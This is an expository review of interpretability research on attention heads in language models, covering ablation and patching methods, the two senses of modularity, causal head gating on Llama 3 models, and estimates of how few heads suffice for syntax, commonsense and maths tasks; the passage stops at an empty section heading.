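# Sparse task-sufficient sub-circuits in large language models: modularity and interactions between attention heads

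## Attention heads, circuits and two meanings of modularity

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It consists of a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads move information from one token position to another, and the MLP then transforms the information at each position separately. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Larger models have hundreds or thousands of heads.

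Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal components. A standard experiment for finding the role of attention heads is to switch some of them off and see what the model can still do. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces this method to pruning studies from 2019, which removed most heads without catastrophic loss of performance. Such results can suggest that each part of a model has one job. Whether that is true depends on how heads affect one another, which follows from what a head computes.

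### What an attention head computes

At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and every head and MLP reads from it and adds a result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, break the work of a head into three steps. The head multiplies the residual-stream vector xⱼ at each position j by a learned matrix V, which gives a "value" vector. For each position i it then takes a weighted average of these value vectors, with weights Aᵢⱼ. Last, it multiplies the average by an output matrix O and adds the product to the residual stream at position i:

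output at position i = O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · V xⱼ

The weights come from two further learned matrices. One turns the vector at position i into a "query", the other turns the vector at position j into a "key", and the dot product of query and key gives a score. A softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A head therefore has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, and V and O determine what information it carries over from them.

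A much-studied example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In a task called indirect object identification, GPT-2 small correctly continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few heads near the end of the model, called name movers, place an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object and copy it towards the output. This raises the logit of "Mary", the raw score from which the model computes the token's probability.

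Heads in the same layer do not receive each other's outputs. Programmers usually implement a layer by stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals running each head separately and summing. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, write the whole layer, leaving out normalisation, as two additions:

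x′ = x + Σₕ headₕ(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

All heads in the layer read the same input x, so if two of them interact in their effect on the output, the interaction must arise in a later computation that reads both heads' outputs.

### Why later components respond to earlier ones

A later head can read an earlier head's output through its queries, keys or values. Changing the queries or keys alters where the later head attends, and changing the values alters what it moves. The name movers, for example, depend on the earlier S-inhibition heads, which write a signal that enters the name movers' queries and steers their attention away from "John". Switching off the S-inhibition heads removes this guidance without changing the name movers themselves.

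Not every pair of heads interacts. Each head works in a small subspace of the residual stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Two heads can easily write to subspaces where neither disturbs the other, so the amount of interaction has to be measured in each case.

The residual stream at a late layer is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, but these contributions are not independent. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that additive updates are not linear in any sense that helps with prediction. If an experimenter adds a vector v to the stream after layer q, the stream at a later layer is not simply the old sum plus v, because every component after q now computes its contribution from a changed input, and the MLPs and normalisation steps respond to that change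 non-linearly. Removing a head is the same intervention with v equal to minus the head's output, so the effect of removing two heads need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each.

### Circuits and ablation

Researchers treat the model as a graph to identify which components carry out a task. The nodes are heads, MLPs or smaller units, and the edges are the routes from one node's output to another node. A circuit is a part of this graph that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification. They left all MLPs running, so their claim is about which heads the task needs when the MLPs are intact.

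Testing such a proposal requires ablation, which means replacing a component's output with something that no longer carries the relevant information. Three replacements are common.

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy in practice.
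- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant.
- Resampling ablation substitutes the output that the component produced on a different prompt.

The results of mean ablation depend a lot on the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names ("A", "B" and "C") because every sentence in the original task repeats a name, and averaging over those sentences would have preserved that information. They also averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

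Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. When they tested published circuits themselves, seemingly minor changes in method produced markedly different scores. This is partly because the circuit has to do more when the other heads are replaced with zero. It must then supply the grammar as well as the names, whereas a replacement that preserves generic grammatical processing leaves it only the names to supply. In *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which examines circuits for string-editing operations, zero and mean ablation agreed closely on binary operations but disagreed on unary ones. A claim that certain heads are enough for a task is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the other heads.

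### Activation patching

Resampling ablation is one use of activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Patching only picks out components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the language.

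The direction of copying also affects what the experiment tests. In noising, the experimenter copies activations from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the key information, into a run on the clean prompt and looks for whatever breaks the behaviour. In denoising, the experimenter copies activations from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one and looks for whatever restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of what is necessary to maintain a behaviour and denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore it.

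"Sufficient to restore" is a weaker condition than it sounds, because a late component's clean activation already reflects the computation of earlier components. Copying in that activation can restore the right answer even though the component could not have produced it by itself. Their example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the neuron depends on the head's output.

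### Sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

A stricter usage for heads avoids this problem. A set of heads is sufficient for a task if the model still performs the task, to a stated threshold, after all the other heads are ablated. A head is necessary if ablating it alone lowers performance. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applies necessity to whole circuits. Because removing any large set lowers performance somewhat, it compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size and mix of component types.

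Faithfulness puts a number on sufficiency: how closely the circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong name, which averages 3.56 in the full GPT-2 small. A circuit that reached 2.67 would recover 75% of it. Other researchers subtract a baseline first. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) the formula is

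faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the chosen performance measure and "nothing" means the model after ablation of every component under study. If that stripped model still scored 0.56, the same circuit would come out at 70%. A high score can also mislead. Some heads push against the correct answer, and a circuit that leaves them out may match or even exceed the full model while missing part of what the model does.

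### Two heads, four states

The relation between these terms is easiest to see in a model with only two heads, A and B, in the same layer, and a later component that reads both. The task score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways the later component might combine its inputs: either one is enough (OR), both are required (AND), or their contributions add up (ADDER).

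| Head A | Head B | Score under OR | Score under AND | Score under ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| off | on | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under OR, {A} and {B} are each sufficient sets. Both are minimal, since neither can lose a member and still work, and they share no heads. Neither head is necessary, because the score stays at 1 when either one is ablated alone. Under AND, the only sufficient set is {A, B}, and both heads are necessary.

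Under OR, switching A off has no effect on the task if B is on, but makes the task fail if B is off. A's effect is therefore defined only for a given state of B, and averaging the two results would describe a situation that never occurs. An experimenter who ablates heads one at a time in the intact model would wrongly conclude that neither A nor B contributes to the task. That conclusion assumes that removing one component has the same effect whatever the others are doing. Kadem and Zheng identify this assumption and note that it often fails in neural networks.

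A's effect also depends on B under AND, but in the opposite direction. It is 1 when B is on and 0 when B is off. Single ablations identify both heads in this case, because both are on in the intact model and each matters when the other is on. Heimersheim and Nanda observe a matching asymmetry between noising and denoising. Noising one head at a time finds both heads under AND and neither under OR, and denoising one head at a time does the reverse. Only under ADDER is A's effect the same, 0.5, whether B is on or off.

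The ADDER column also shows why the definition of sufficiency should include the threshold. If a score of 0.5 counts as preserving the task, {A} and {B} are each sufficient, just as under OR, even though the heads are not redundant and removing either one lowers the score. Two separate sufficient sets are therefore evidence of redundancy only when the threshold is close to full performance.

Real models don't fit any column of the table exactly, but the patterns do occur. Chen and colleagues sorted the connections of GPT-2 small into the three types by comparing noising with denoising on indirect object identification. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the output. Removing a single OR connection did little. Removing two AND connections was about as bad as removing one, and removing two ADDER connections was clearly worse than removing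 one. The OR result is largely expected from the sorting, since a connection counted as OR when noising had missed it, so the comparison of one removal with two is more informative.

The effects of knocking out a large group of components are harder to interpret. GPT-2 small still did the task well when Wang and colleagues knocked out any single MLP after the first layer, but it failed when they knocked out all eleven together. The MLPs could be redundant in the OR sense, or eleven small losses could have added up.

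### Fixed role and selective damage

A model can be called modular in several senses. In the simplest sense, its architecture is modular because the heads in each layer run in parallel and an experimenter can switch off each one separately. Every transformer is modular in this sense by design, regardless of what its heads learn during training. Experiments can refute the claim that a model is modular in either of two other senses.

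The first meaning of modularity is *fixed role*, where a head's effect on a task is the same whichever other heads are active. ADDER satisfies this, but OR and AND do not. The second is *selective damage*, where removing certain heads harms one ability and leaves others largely intact. Neurologists reason similarly when a patient loses speech but not memory after an injury.

Damage to a model can be selective even when its heads have no fixed roles. Suppose a model has two heads that name the indirect object and two others that add numbers, and either head in each pair is enough for its task. Removing the naming pair destroys naming and spares addition, but the effect of each head depends on whether its partner is on. Heads can also have fixed roles without the damage being selective. If two heads each supply half the score on naming and half the score on addition, regardless of what the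 other does, their roles are fixed, but any ablation that harms one ability also harms the other.

Distinguishing the two senses of modularity resolves an apparent contradiction in *Causal Head Gating* (2025). Nam, Conklin and colleagues gave each head in several Llama 3 models a fitted number between 0 and 1 that scales its output. They concluded that heads show "low modularity", because their roles depend on interactions with other heads, but also that following instructions and learning from examples in the prompt rely on separable mechanisms. Both conclusions can be true of the same model, because the first is that heads lack fixed roles and the second is that one ability can be damaged selectively.

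The two senses of modularity, selective damage and fixed roles, need separate tests. To test selective damage, Li and Subramani ablated the circuit for a task and compared the loss of accuracy on that task with the average loss from ablating the circuits of five other tasks. They found little selectivity. Across five models, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. However, their circuits mixed heads with whole MLP blocks, and in the model whose shared components they examined closely, most of those components were MLP blocks. The result is therefore weaker evidence against selectivity among attention heads alone. It is not evidence about fixed roles, which have to be tested by measuring the same head's effect repeatedly while changing which other heads are on.

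For real models, we therefore need to ask both whether a small set of heads can suffice for a task and whether each head in the set has its own role. Under OR, either head alone suffices and neither has its own role, so showing that a few heads suffice cannot establish what each one does.

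## Causal head gating: learning which heads a task uses

Ablating heads one at a time misses pairs in which either head alone is enough, and nobody can test every combination, since even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Intervening on a single head can also have too little effect to reveal what it does. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) looked for heads that help a model pick out the list items that meet a condition. Patching one such head often failed to change the model's answer, because other filter heads and backup mechanisms counteracted it. The solution was to learn a selection over all the heads at once.

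Causal head gating, which Nam and colleagues at Princeton presented at NeurIPS in 2025, also treats the heads jointly. It attaches an adjustable gate to every head and searches for gate settings under which the model does the task well. At each step, the search uses gradients to calculate how a small change in each gate would affect performance, then adjusts all the gates together.

Causal head gating needs less preparation than activation patching, which requires pairs of prompts that differ only in the information under study. Such pairs are hard to write for open-ended tasks. For example, Nam and colleagues cite two competition maths problems that no single template could produce, one about an infinite sum of cosines and the other about the complex roots of a quadratic equation. Gating needs only prompts and their correct continuations, which can be worked solutions many steps long.

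### One gate per head

The gate G, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the head's weighted average of value vectors before the output matrix O:

gated output at position i = O · (G · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · V xⱼ)

Since O is linear, this is the same as scaling everything the head adds to the residual stream. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, a gate of 0 is zero ablation, and a gate of 0.5 halves the head's contribution. The same gate applies at every token position and on every prompt in the dataset.

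Fitting adjusts one number per head, which would be 144 numbers for GPT-2 small, and leaves the model's weights frozen. It takes minutes even on models with billions of parameters. Because it adjusts so few numbers, fitting can add little to what the model can do, and it mostly selects among computations the model already performs.

Closing a gate amounts to zero-ablating the head, so the method has the same drawback as zero ablation. A head that only supplies later components with a constant offset can look important, even though it carries no information about the particular prompt.

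### The loss and the three fits

To fit the gates, Nam and colleagues minimise the following loss:

L(G) = − Σ log P(y | x; G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

The first sum, taken over the dataset, is the negative log-likelihood, where x is a prompt and y its correct continuation. It falls as the gated model gives the correct continuation a higher probability. Minimising it opens the gates of heads that raise this probability and closes those of heads that lower it.

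If a head makes no difference to the task, however, the likelihood doesn't consistently push its gate up or down, so the gate stays near its starting value. If two gates both end at 0.9, one may be high because the task needs the head and the other because it started near 0.9, and we can't distinguish these cases from a single fit.

The second term in the loss separates them by pushing each gate slightly open or closed. It sums σ⁻¹(G) = log(G / (1 − G)) over all the heads, which puts each gate on an unbounded scale where 0.5 becomes 0, 0.95 becomes about 2.9 and 0.05 becomes about −2.9. The weight λ sets the strength and direction of the push. Opening a gate lowers the loss if λ is positive, and closing it does if λ is negative. Nam and colleagues clip σ⁻¹ so that the likelihood remains the dominant term. Without clipping, the loss could fall without limit as gates approached 0 or 1, regardless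 of how well the model performed the task.

The procedure has three stages:

1. Fit the gates with λ = 0, using the likelihood alone.
2. Starting from that result, fit them again with λ > 0, which nudges gates towards 1. The resulting gates are called G⁺.
3. Starting again from the result of stage 1, fit them with λ < 0, which nudges gates towards 0. The resulting gates are called G⁻.

G⁺ and G⁻ share a starting point so that a difference between them reflects the direction of the push. Two fits from unrelated starting points could differ just because they converged on different combinations of heads.

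### Three roles and their scores

A head that helps the task should stay open in both of the later fits, and a head that harms it should stay closed in both. A head that makes no difference should follow the push, open in G⁺ and closed in G⁻. Nam and colleagues call these roles facilitating, interfering and irrelevant, and score every head on all three:

facilitation = G⁻

interference = 1 − G⁺

irrelevance = G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)

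The irrelevance formula above matches the paper's table of roles and fits the definition, but G⁺ and G⁻ are swapped in the paper's running text. Three hypothetical heads show how the scores work.

| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Q | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.931 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.095 |

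P is facilitating, because its gate stays at 0.90 even when the third fit pushes gates towards 0. Q is irrelevant, because its gate moves in whichever direction it is pushed. R is interfering, because its gate stays at 0.10 even when pushed towards 1. G⁺ alone would not separate P from Q, and G⁻ alone would not separate Q from R. If G⁺ and G⁻ were swapped, the irrelevance of Q would be 0.001.

The scores add up to 1 + G⁻ × (1 − G⁺), so they are not shares of a whole. The sum is noticeably above 1 when a gate stays open under the push towards 0 but closes under the push towards 1. The taxonomy has no name for this pattern, which could arise if a head helps in a sparse model but hinders when many other heads are active. Nam and colleagues report that G⁺ and G⁻ diverge in rare cases, possibly because of richer interactions between heads. Since irrelevant heads diverge by design, this presumably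 refers to cases outside the three expected patterns.

The documentation for the package that accompanies the paper, PyPI's *Causal Head Gating (CHG)*, reverses the sign of the push relative to the paper, so anyone running the method should check which convention their code follows. Its table of roles also labels the pattern of Q as interfering and the pattern of R as irrelevant, so a user relying on it would mistake harmless heads for harmful ones. The documentation's example uses a regularisation weight of 0.15, with 500 updates before the push begins and 500 regularised updates, but does not present these as the settings used for the published results.

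### What a high score measures

It is tempting to read a facilitation score of 0.90 as a measure of how much a head contributes. The loss does not support that reading. Suppose all the other gates are fixed, and that opening one head's gate lowers the negative log-likelihood at a constant rate b. In the fit that pushes gates towards 0, the gate settles where the benefit of opening it a little further balances the push:

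b × G × (1 − G) = |λ|

The product G × (1 − G) is never larger than 1/4, so when b is less than four times |λ|, the equation has no solution and the gate closes. The gate settles at 0.89 when b is ten times |λ| and at 0.99 when b is a hundred times |λ|.

The facilitation score is therefore nearly binary, with a threshold that depends on λ. A head with a small but real benefit can be scored as irrelevant, while two facilitating heads whose benefits differ tenfold may score 0.89 and 0.99. Real gate values will not match these numbers exactly, because b changes as the other gates change.

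That dependence on other gates matters most for redundant heads. In the OR pair from the previous section, A or B alone is enough for the task. While both gates are open, closing either one does not hurt performance, and the push towards 1 leaves both open. The push towards 0 lowers both until performance starts to drop. If B's gate is by then slightly lower than A's, the task depends more on A, so A's gate holds while B's keeps falling. A ends up labelled facilitating and B irrelevant, although they do the same job and a slightly different start could have swapped the labels.

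Gating still does better here than ablating heads one at a time. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) adapts the method to study why models answer questions when they should abstain, and uses it because fitting all the gates jointly can identify interacting components together. But the label "irrelevant" for B only means that the model can do the task without B while A is on.

A high G⁻ means that the reduced model depends on the head after the fit has closed many other gates. The head may still not be necessary in the stricter sense of the previous section. For example, neither head of an OR pair is necessary in that sense. Nam and colleagues nonetheless describe heads with a high G⁻ as likely necessary for the task, and *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026), which applies the gates to overconfident errors, also takes activity under sparsity to indicate necessity.

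Under AND, both heads stay open in both fits and count as facilitating. The same is true under ADDER if each head's separate contribution is above the threshold. One set of scores is therefore not enough to tell whether a facilitating head has a fixed role or works only together with another head.

### Checking the scores by ablation

If the labels are correct, ablating facilitating heads should lower performance, ablating interfering heads should raise it, and ablating irrelevant heads should change nothing. Nam and colleagues tested this on four models from Meta's Llama 3 family: the 1-billion, 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, and an instruction-tuned version of the 3-billion model. The tasks were maths problems from OpenMathInstruct-2, syntax problems from BIG-Bench, and multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. They fitted the gates with ten random seeds for each of the twelve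 combinations of model and task.

The test started from the model with its gates set to G⁺, which keeps more heads active than G⁻. Nam and colleagues ranked the heads by one of the three scores. They then worked down the ranking, comparing the log-probability of the correct text with the heads' gates at 1 and at 0. They plotted the result for the top 50 heads in each ranking.

As predicted, log-probability fell as more facilitating heads were ablated, stayed nearly level for irrelevant heads, and rose for interfering heads until none were left. It is expected that the rise would end, because the ranking continues past the interfering heads to heads with low scores.

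Some of this agreement is expected, because the gates were fitted to maximise the log-probability of the correct text, which the check also measures. The fitting would have been unlikely to close the gates of interfering heads unless doing so raised that log-probability. The agreement does show that the labels still hold when partly open gates are replaced with gates of exactly 0 or 1.

The result for facilitating heads is more informative because of the choice of baseline. Heads scored as irrelevant are still on in G⁺, so any that could substitute for the facilitating heads were available during the test. Ablating the facilitating heads still reduced performance, so the remaining heads could not fully replace them. However, Nam and colleagues ablated the heads progressively, so the curves describe growing groups. A few important heads could account for much of a decline, so the curves do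 not confirm every head's label.

### Comparison with causal mediation

The second check compared the scores with a quite different method, causal mediation analysis. Here, it patches one head at a time and measures how much the patch changes the model's behaviour. Researchers had already used it to find heads with particular functions in two kinds of task, and Nam and colleagues repeated both analyses on the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

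The first kind concerns function vectors, which are internal representations of the task that a set of examples demonstrates. The six tasks were giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and turning singular nouns into plurals. Each prompt contained ten worked examples followed by a query. To corrupt a prompt, Nam and colleagues shuffled the answers among the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They then patched in the output of one head from the intact prompt and measured how much performance recovered. They counted a head as mediating if its effect was at least three standard deviations above the average.

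The second kind tests abstract rules. In the ABA rule the third item repeats the first, as in "flow, Started, flow", and in the ABB rule it repeats the second. Earlier work described a mechanism with three kinds of head. Symbol abstraction heads represent each word by its place in the pattern, symbolic induction heads predict which place comes next, and retrieval heads retrieve the word that belongs there. The prompt pairs used to find these heads either gave the same word a different place in the pattern or swapped the words while keeping the rule. Patching between the prompts in a pair shows whether a head changes the rule the model follows or the word it produces.

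In both cases, the mediating heads had higher facilitation scores on average than the remaining heads. The t statistic, which is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, was 8.52 for the function-vector tasks and 11.18 for the rule tasks. Values this large would be very unlikely if the two groups had the same true average. Some mediating heads may still not be facilitating, and some of the other heads may be.

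The two methods should also disagree on some heads. Patching from a shuffled prompt identifies heads that respond to whether the examples demonstrate a task. A head that reads the query word or keeps the answer in the right format behaves similarly on the original and shuffled prompts, so patching tends to miss it. Gating can still mark that head as facilitating, because closing its gate lowers the probability of the answer.

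### Taking the highest score over several runs

For the comparison, Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each function-vector task and twenty times for each rule task, and gave each head its highest facilitation score from any run. They wanted to know whether a head belongs to any sufficient set, and a head left out in one run may belong to the set found in another. In the OR pair, for example, if A survives in half of the runs and B in the other half, averaging would give each head about 0.5. Taking the maximum gives both a high score, which is correct because either head can do the job.

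Taking the maximum assumes that one high score is evidence that a head belongs to a working set. But a gate might stay open by accident, for example because fitting ended before the gate had finished moving. If a head has a 10% chance of scoring high in any one run for reasons unrelated to its function, the chance of at least one high score is 65% over ten independent runs and 88% over twenty.

The same rule applied to mediating and non-mediating heads, so accidental high scores alone would not produce a difference between the groups, but they could enlarge an existing one. If mediating heads scored high in 30% of runs and other heads in 10%, then over ten runs 97% of the mediating heads and 65% of the others would score high at least once, and the gap would grow from 20 to 32 percentage points.

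On the syntax, commonsense and maths tasks, roughly 70% of the heads in the same 3-billion-parameter model reached a facilitation score of 0.5 in at least one of ten runs. The comparison with mediation is therefore good evidence that gating tends to find heads that patching also finds, but weaker evidence about how regularly a given head takes part in the task.

### Limits of the method

Because the gates are soft, a fitted solution can rely on many heads at partial strength. A head with a gate of 0.4 is only partly ablated, so showing that a set of heads is sufficient, in the sense of the previous section, requires setting every gate to 0 or 1 and measuring performance again. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids partial gates by learning a binary mask over heads. Each head is either selected or not when the model runs, but the training updates treat the choice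 as continuous, which makes the gradients approximate. The paper studies whether a model reports a position or answers "none", and the learned masks changed this behaviour more than random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers did.

Causal head gating leaves every MLP running, as Wang and colleagues did, so MLPs may do much of the computation that follows from a head's output. The loss doesn't require this restriction. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* adds a gate for each MLP and fits all the gates with a similar three-stage procedure. One gate per MLP is coarse, though, because it scales the MLP's entire output.

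The scores also do not show what a facilitating head computes. In the antonym task, the model has to infer from the ten examples that it should give antonyms, and to find the antonym of the query word. A head that does either job will be facilitating, and the score does not show which job it does. The problem is greater for maths, where the correct continuation is a worked solution in English and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. A head that only helps to predict the notation also raises the likelihood of that solution. Nam and colleagues recommend using the method for exploration, alongside techniques that test a specific hypothesis. They also developed a contrastive variant that compares two versions of a task to separate some of these functions.

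Finally, the same head may be labeled facilitating with one random seed and irrelevant with another, so Nam and colleagues advise that several fits may be needed. A single fit gives one combination of gates under which the model does the task, and the labels are relative to that combination.

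## How few heads are enough for a task

Even before today's large language models, researchers knew that transformers could lose many of their attention heads. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation models, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. They learned a gate for each encoder head and penalised open gates, much as causal head gating does when it pushes gates towards 0. On English–Russian translation, they removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads, and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by only 0.15. Heads with specialised roles, many of them linguistic, were the last to be removed.

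Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained translation models and BERT, and found that a large share of the heads made little difference. Some layers worked with a single head. A reviewer pointed out in the published NeurIPS reviews (2019) that the single-head finding was an oracle result, meaning that it relied on information nobody would have in practice, such as which head to keep. Michel and colleagues also found that the layers through which a translation model's decoder reads the encoder's output depended more on having several heads.

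These studies do not show how many heads a current large language model needs. A translation model only has to translate, so it can do without any head that does not help with that, but a head that is useless for one of a large language model's many tasks may be essential for another. BERT does not generate text one token at a time, and the count by Voita and colleagues excludes the decoder, the part of their model that does. Nam and colleagues note that research on pruning heads has mostly covered small custom-trained transformers and BERT-like models, with little on models such as GPT and Llama.

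### How many heads causal head gating keeps

Nam and colleagues fitted gates to the Llama 3 models, and their results can be used to estimate a head count for each of their three tasks. They treated a head as having a role if its score for that role was at least 0.5, and reported the results as shares of all heads. The counts below are those shares multiplied by the number of heads in each model: 512 in Llama 3.2 1B (16 layers of 32), 672 in Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers of 24) and 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers of 32). They are approximate because the published shares combine the models.

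| Task | Irrelevant | Facilitating | Facilitating heads in 1B | in 3B | in 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0% | 25.6% | 131 | 172 | 262 |
| Commonsense | 64.6% | 27.4% | 140 | 184 | 281 |
| Maths | 39.0% | 52.6% | 269 | 353 | 539 |

The remaining 8% to 11% of heads either interfere with the task or reach 0.5 on none of the three scores.

For syntax and commonsense, the facilitating heads can fairly be called sparse as a proportion of all heads. But 262 heads is still ten times the 26 in the circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out for indirect object identification, and far too many to study one by one. For maths, the facilitating heads are not sparse, because they make up more than half of the total.

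The proportions hardly change with model size. Nam and colleagues compared the score distributions of every pair of models and found an average correlation of 99.2%, with a minimum of 94.9%. Since the models have different numbers of heads, these correlations must compare the overall spread of scores rather than individual heads. A constant share means that the number of facilitating heads doubles between the 1B and 8B models. If syntax problems required a fixed number of heads, the share should have halved.

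The counts also do not come from a direct test of sufficiency, because the ablation check started from the denser gates, G⁺, and never ran the model on the facilitating heads alone. Nam and colleagues therefore write that the shares suggest compact circuits are sufficient. A model reduced to 172 heads might do the syntax task nearly as well as the full model, or the task might also depend on many other heads whose gates ended at 0.2 or 0.3.

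The higher share for maths probably has more than one cause. Nam and colleagues attribute it to the complexity of a many-step task, but the length of the answers could also contribute. The loss, as written, sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in a worked solution, so a head that adds 0.001 per token adds 0.3 over 300 tokens but only 0.001 to a one-token answer. Because the push towards 0 is the same for every task, a head with a small benefit per token could stay open in maths and close on multiple-choice questions. This would not happen if the code averages over tokens instead.

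### K-MSHC and the meaning of its threshold

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, set out to find minimal sufficient sets directly. The name stands for "K-minimum sufficient head circuit", and they applied the method to Gemma-9B, a Google model. Their definition starts from a threshold:

threshold = S(B) + ε × (S(M) − S(B))

S is a score on the task, M is the full model, and B is a baseline model with some heads switched off. The parameter ε sets the threshold for how much of the lost performance has to come back. The goal is to find the smallest set of heads H such that switching off all of H, then switching any K of its heads back on, brings the score up to the threshold.

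The formula requires a lot of redundancy. With K = 10, a set of 30 heads qualifies only if every one of its 30 million ten-head subsets is enough for the task. But any set of exactly K heads also qualifies, because switching all K back on restores the intact model. Chowdhary and colleagues also list the property that the model without H contributes little to the task. This would exclude such trivial sets, but the formula does not require it.

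Checking every subset of heads is impossible, so the search has two stages. The first stage slides a window of five layers through the model, switches off all the heads in the window and measures the drop in the score. The heads in the quarter of the layers with the largest drops become the candidates. The second stage switches off all the candidates, then draws ten random subsets, each half the size of the candidate set, and switches each subset back on in turn. If the worst subset misses the threshold, the search discards the heads in it. If all ten subsets pass, the search halves the subset size. It stops when ten random subsets of ten heads each all pass.

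Ten sampled subsets are weak evidence that any ten heads are enough for the task. If one in ten of the possible subsets failed, ten draws would include no failing subset 35% of the time. A failing subset can also contain useful heads, which the search discards along with the others.

The experiments covered three families of tasks, each built from pairs of correct and incorrect examples. The grammar examples tested agreement between a determiner and a noun, as in "that actress" versus "that actresses". The arithmetic examples were equations such as 1338 + 88 = 1426, and the word problems put similar sums into short stories. In both numerical tasks, the wrong answers were about half or one and a half times the right ones, so a rough estimate is enough to spot them.

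Chowdhary and colleagues set ε to 0.25, so a set of heads passes if it recovers a quarter of the lost performance. Examples are equally likely to be correct or incorrect, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Task | Full model | Heads in the critical layers off | Score needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Grammar | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Word problems | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

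A set of heads can count as sufficient for arithmetic if the model separates right from wrong equations 66% of the time, compared with 99% for the full model. For word problems, the pass mark is at the top of the 95% confidence interval (0.53 to 0.61) for the model with the critical layers' heads turned off. Some sets may have passed by chance, since each score came from a batch of at most 100 examples and has a standard error of about five percentage points or more.

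The heads in the other three quarters of the layers stay on throughout, so these sets are not sufficient in the stricter sense used so far. The few heads that are switched back on may only need to supply a missing step, while hundreds of others carry out the rest of the computation.

To compute the score, Chowdhary and colleagues take the final layer's vector at the end-of-sequence token, compress it to at most five dimensions and train a linear classifier to separate correct from incorrect examples. A high score means that this distinction is easy to read from the final layer. The model might still answer wrongly, because the procedure never has it produce an answer. The result is better described as a set of heads that make correct and incorrect examples somewhat easier to tell apart.

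Over 20 trials, the search mostly selected heads in early layers for grammar, in both early layers and layers 11 to 20 for word problems, and throughout the network for arithmetic. To measure overlap between tasks, Chowdhary and colleagues divided the number of heads that two tasks shared by the number that either task used. When they included heads that the search selected less consistently, grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20%. With a stricter cut-off, the overlap was about 9%, compared with 10% for arithmetic and word problems. The most consistently selected heads, which they call "super-heads", overlapped very little between tasks.

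They conclude that each task has dedicated super-heads, but also report that word problems had no dominant ones. The difference between 9% and 10% is too small to support their claim that the two numerical tasks share more of the important heads. The overlaps also need a comparison with chance. Two tasks that each used a random third of the heads would overlap by 20%, and smaller random sets would overlap less. One would therefore expect low overlap among a small number of super-heads even if the tasks' locations in the network were unrelated.

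### Heads that do almost nothing on a given input

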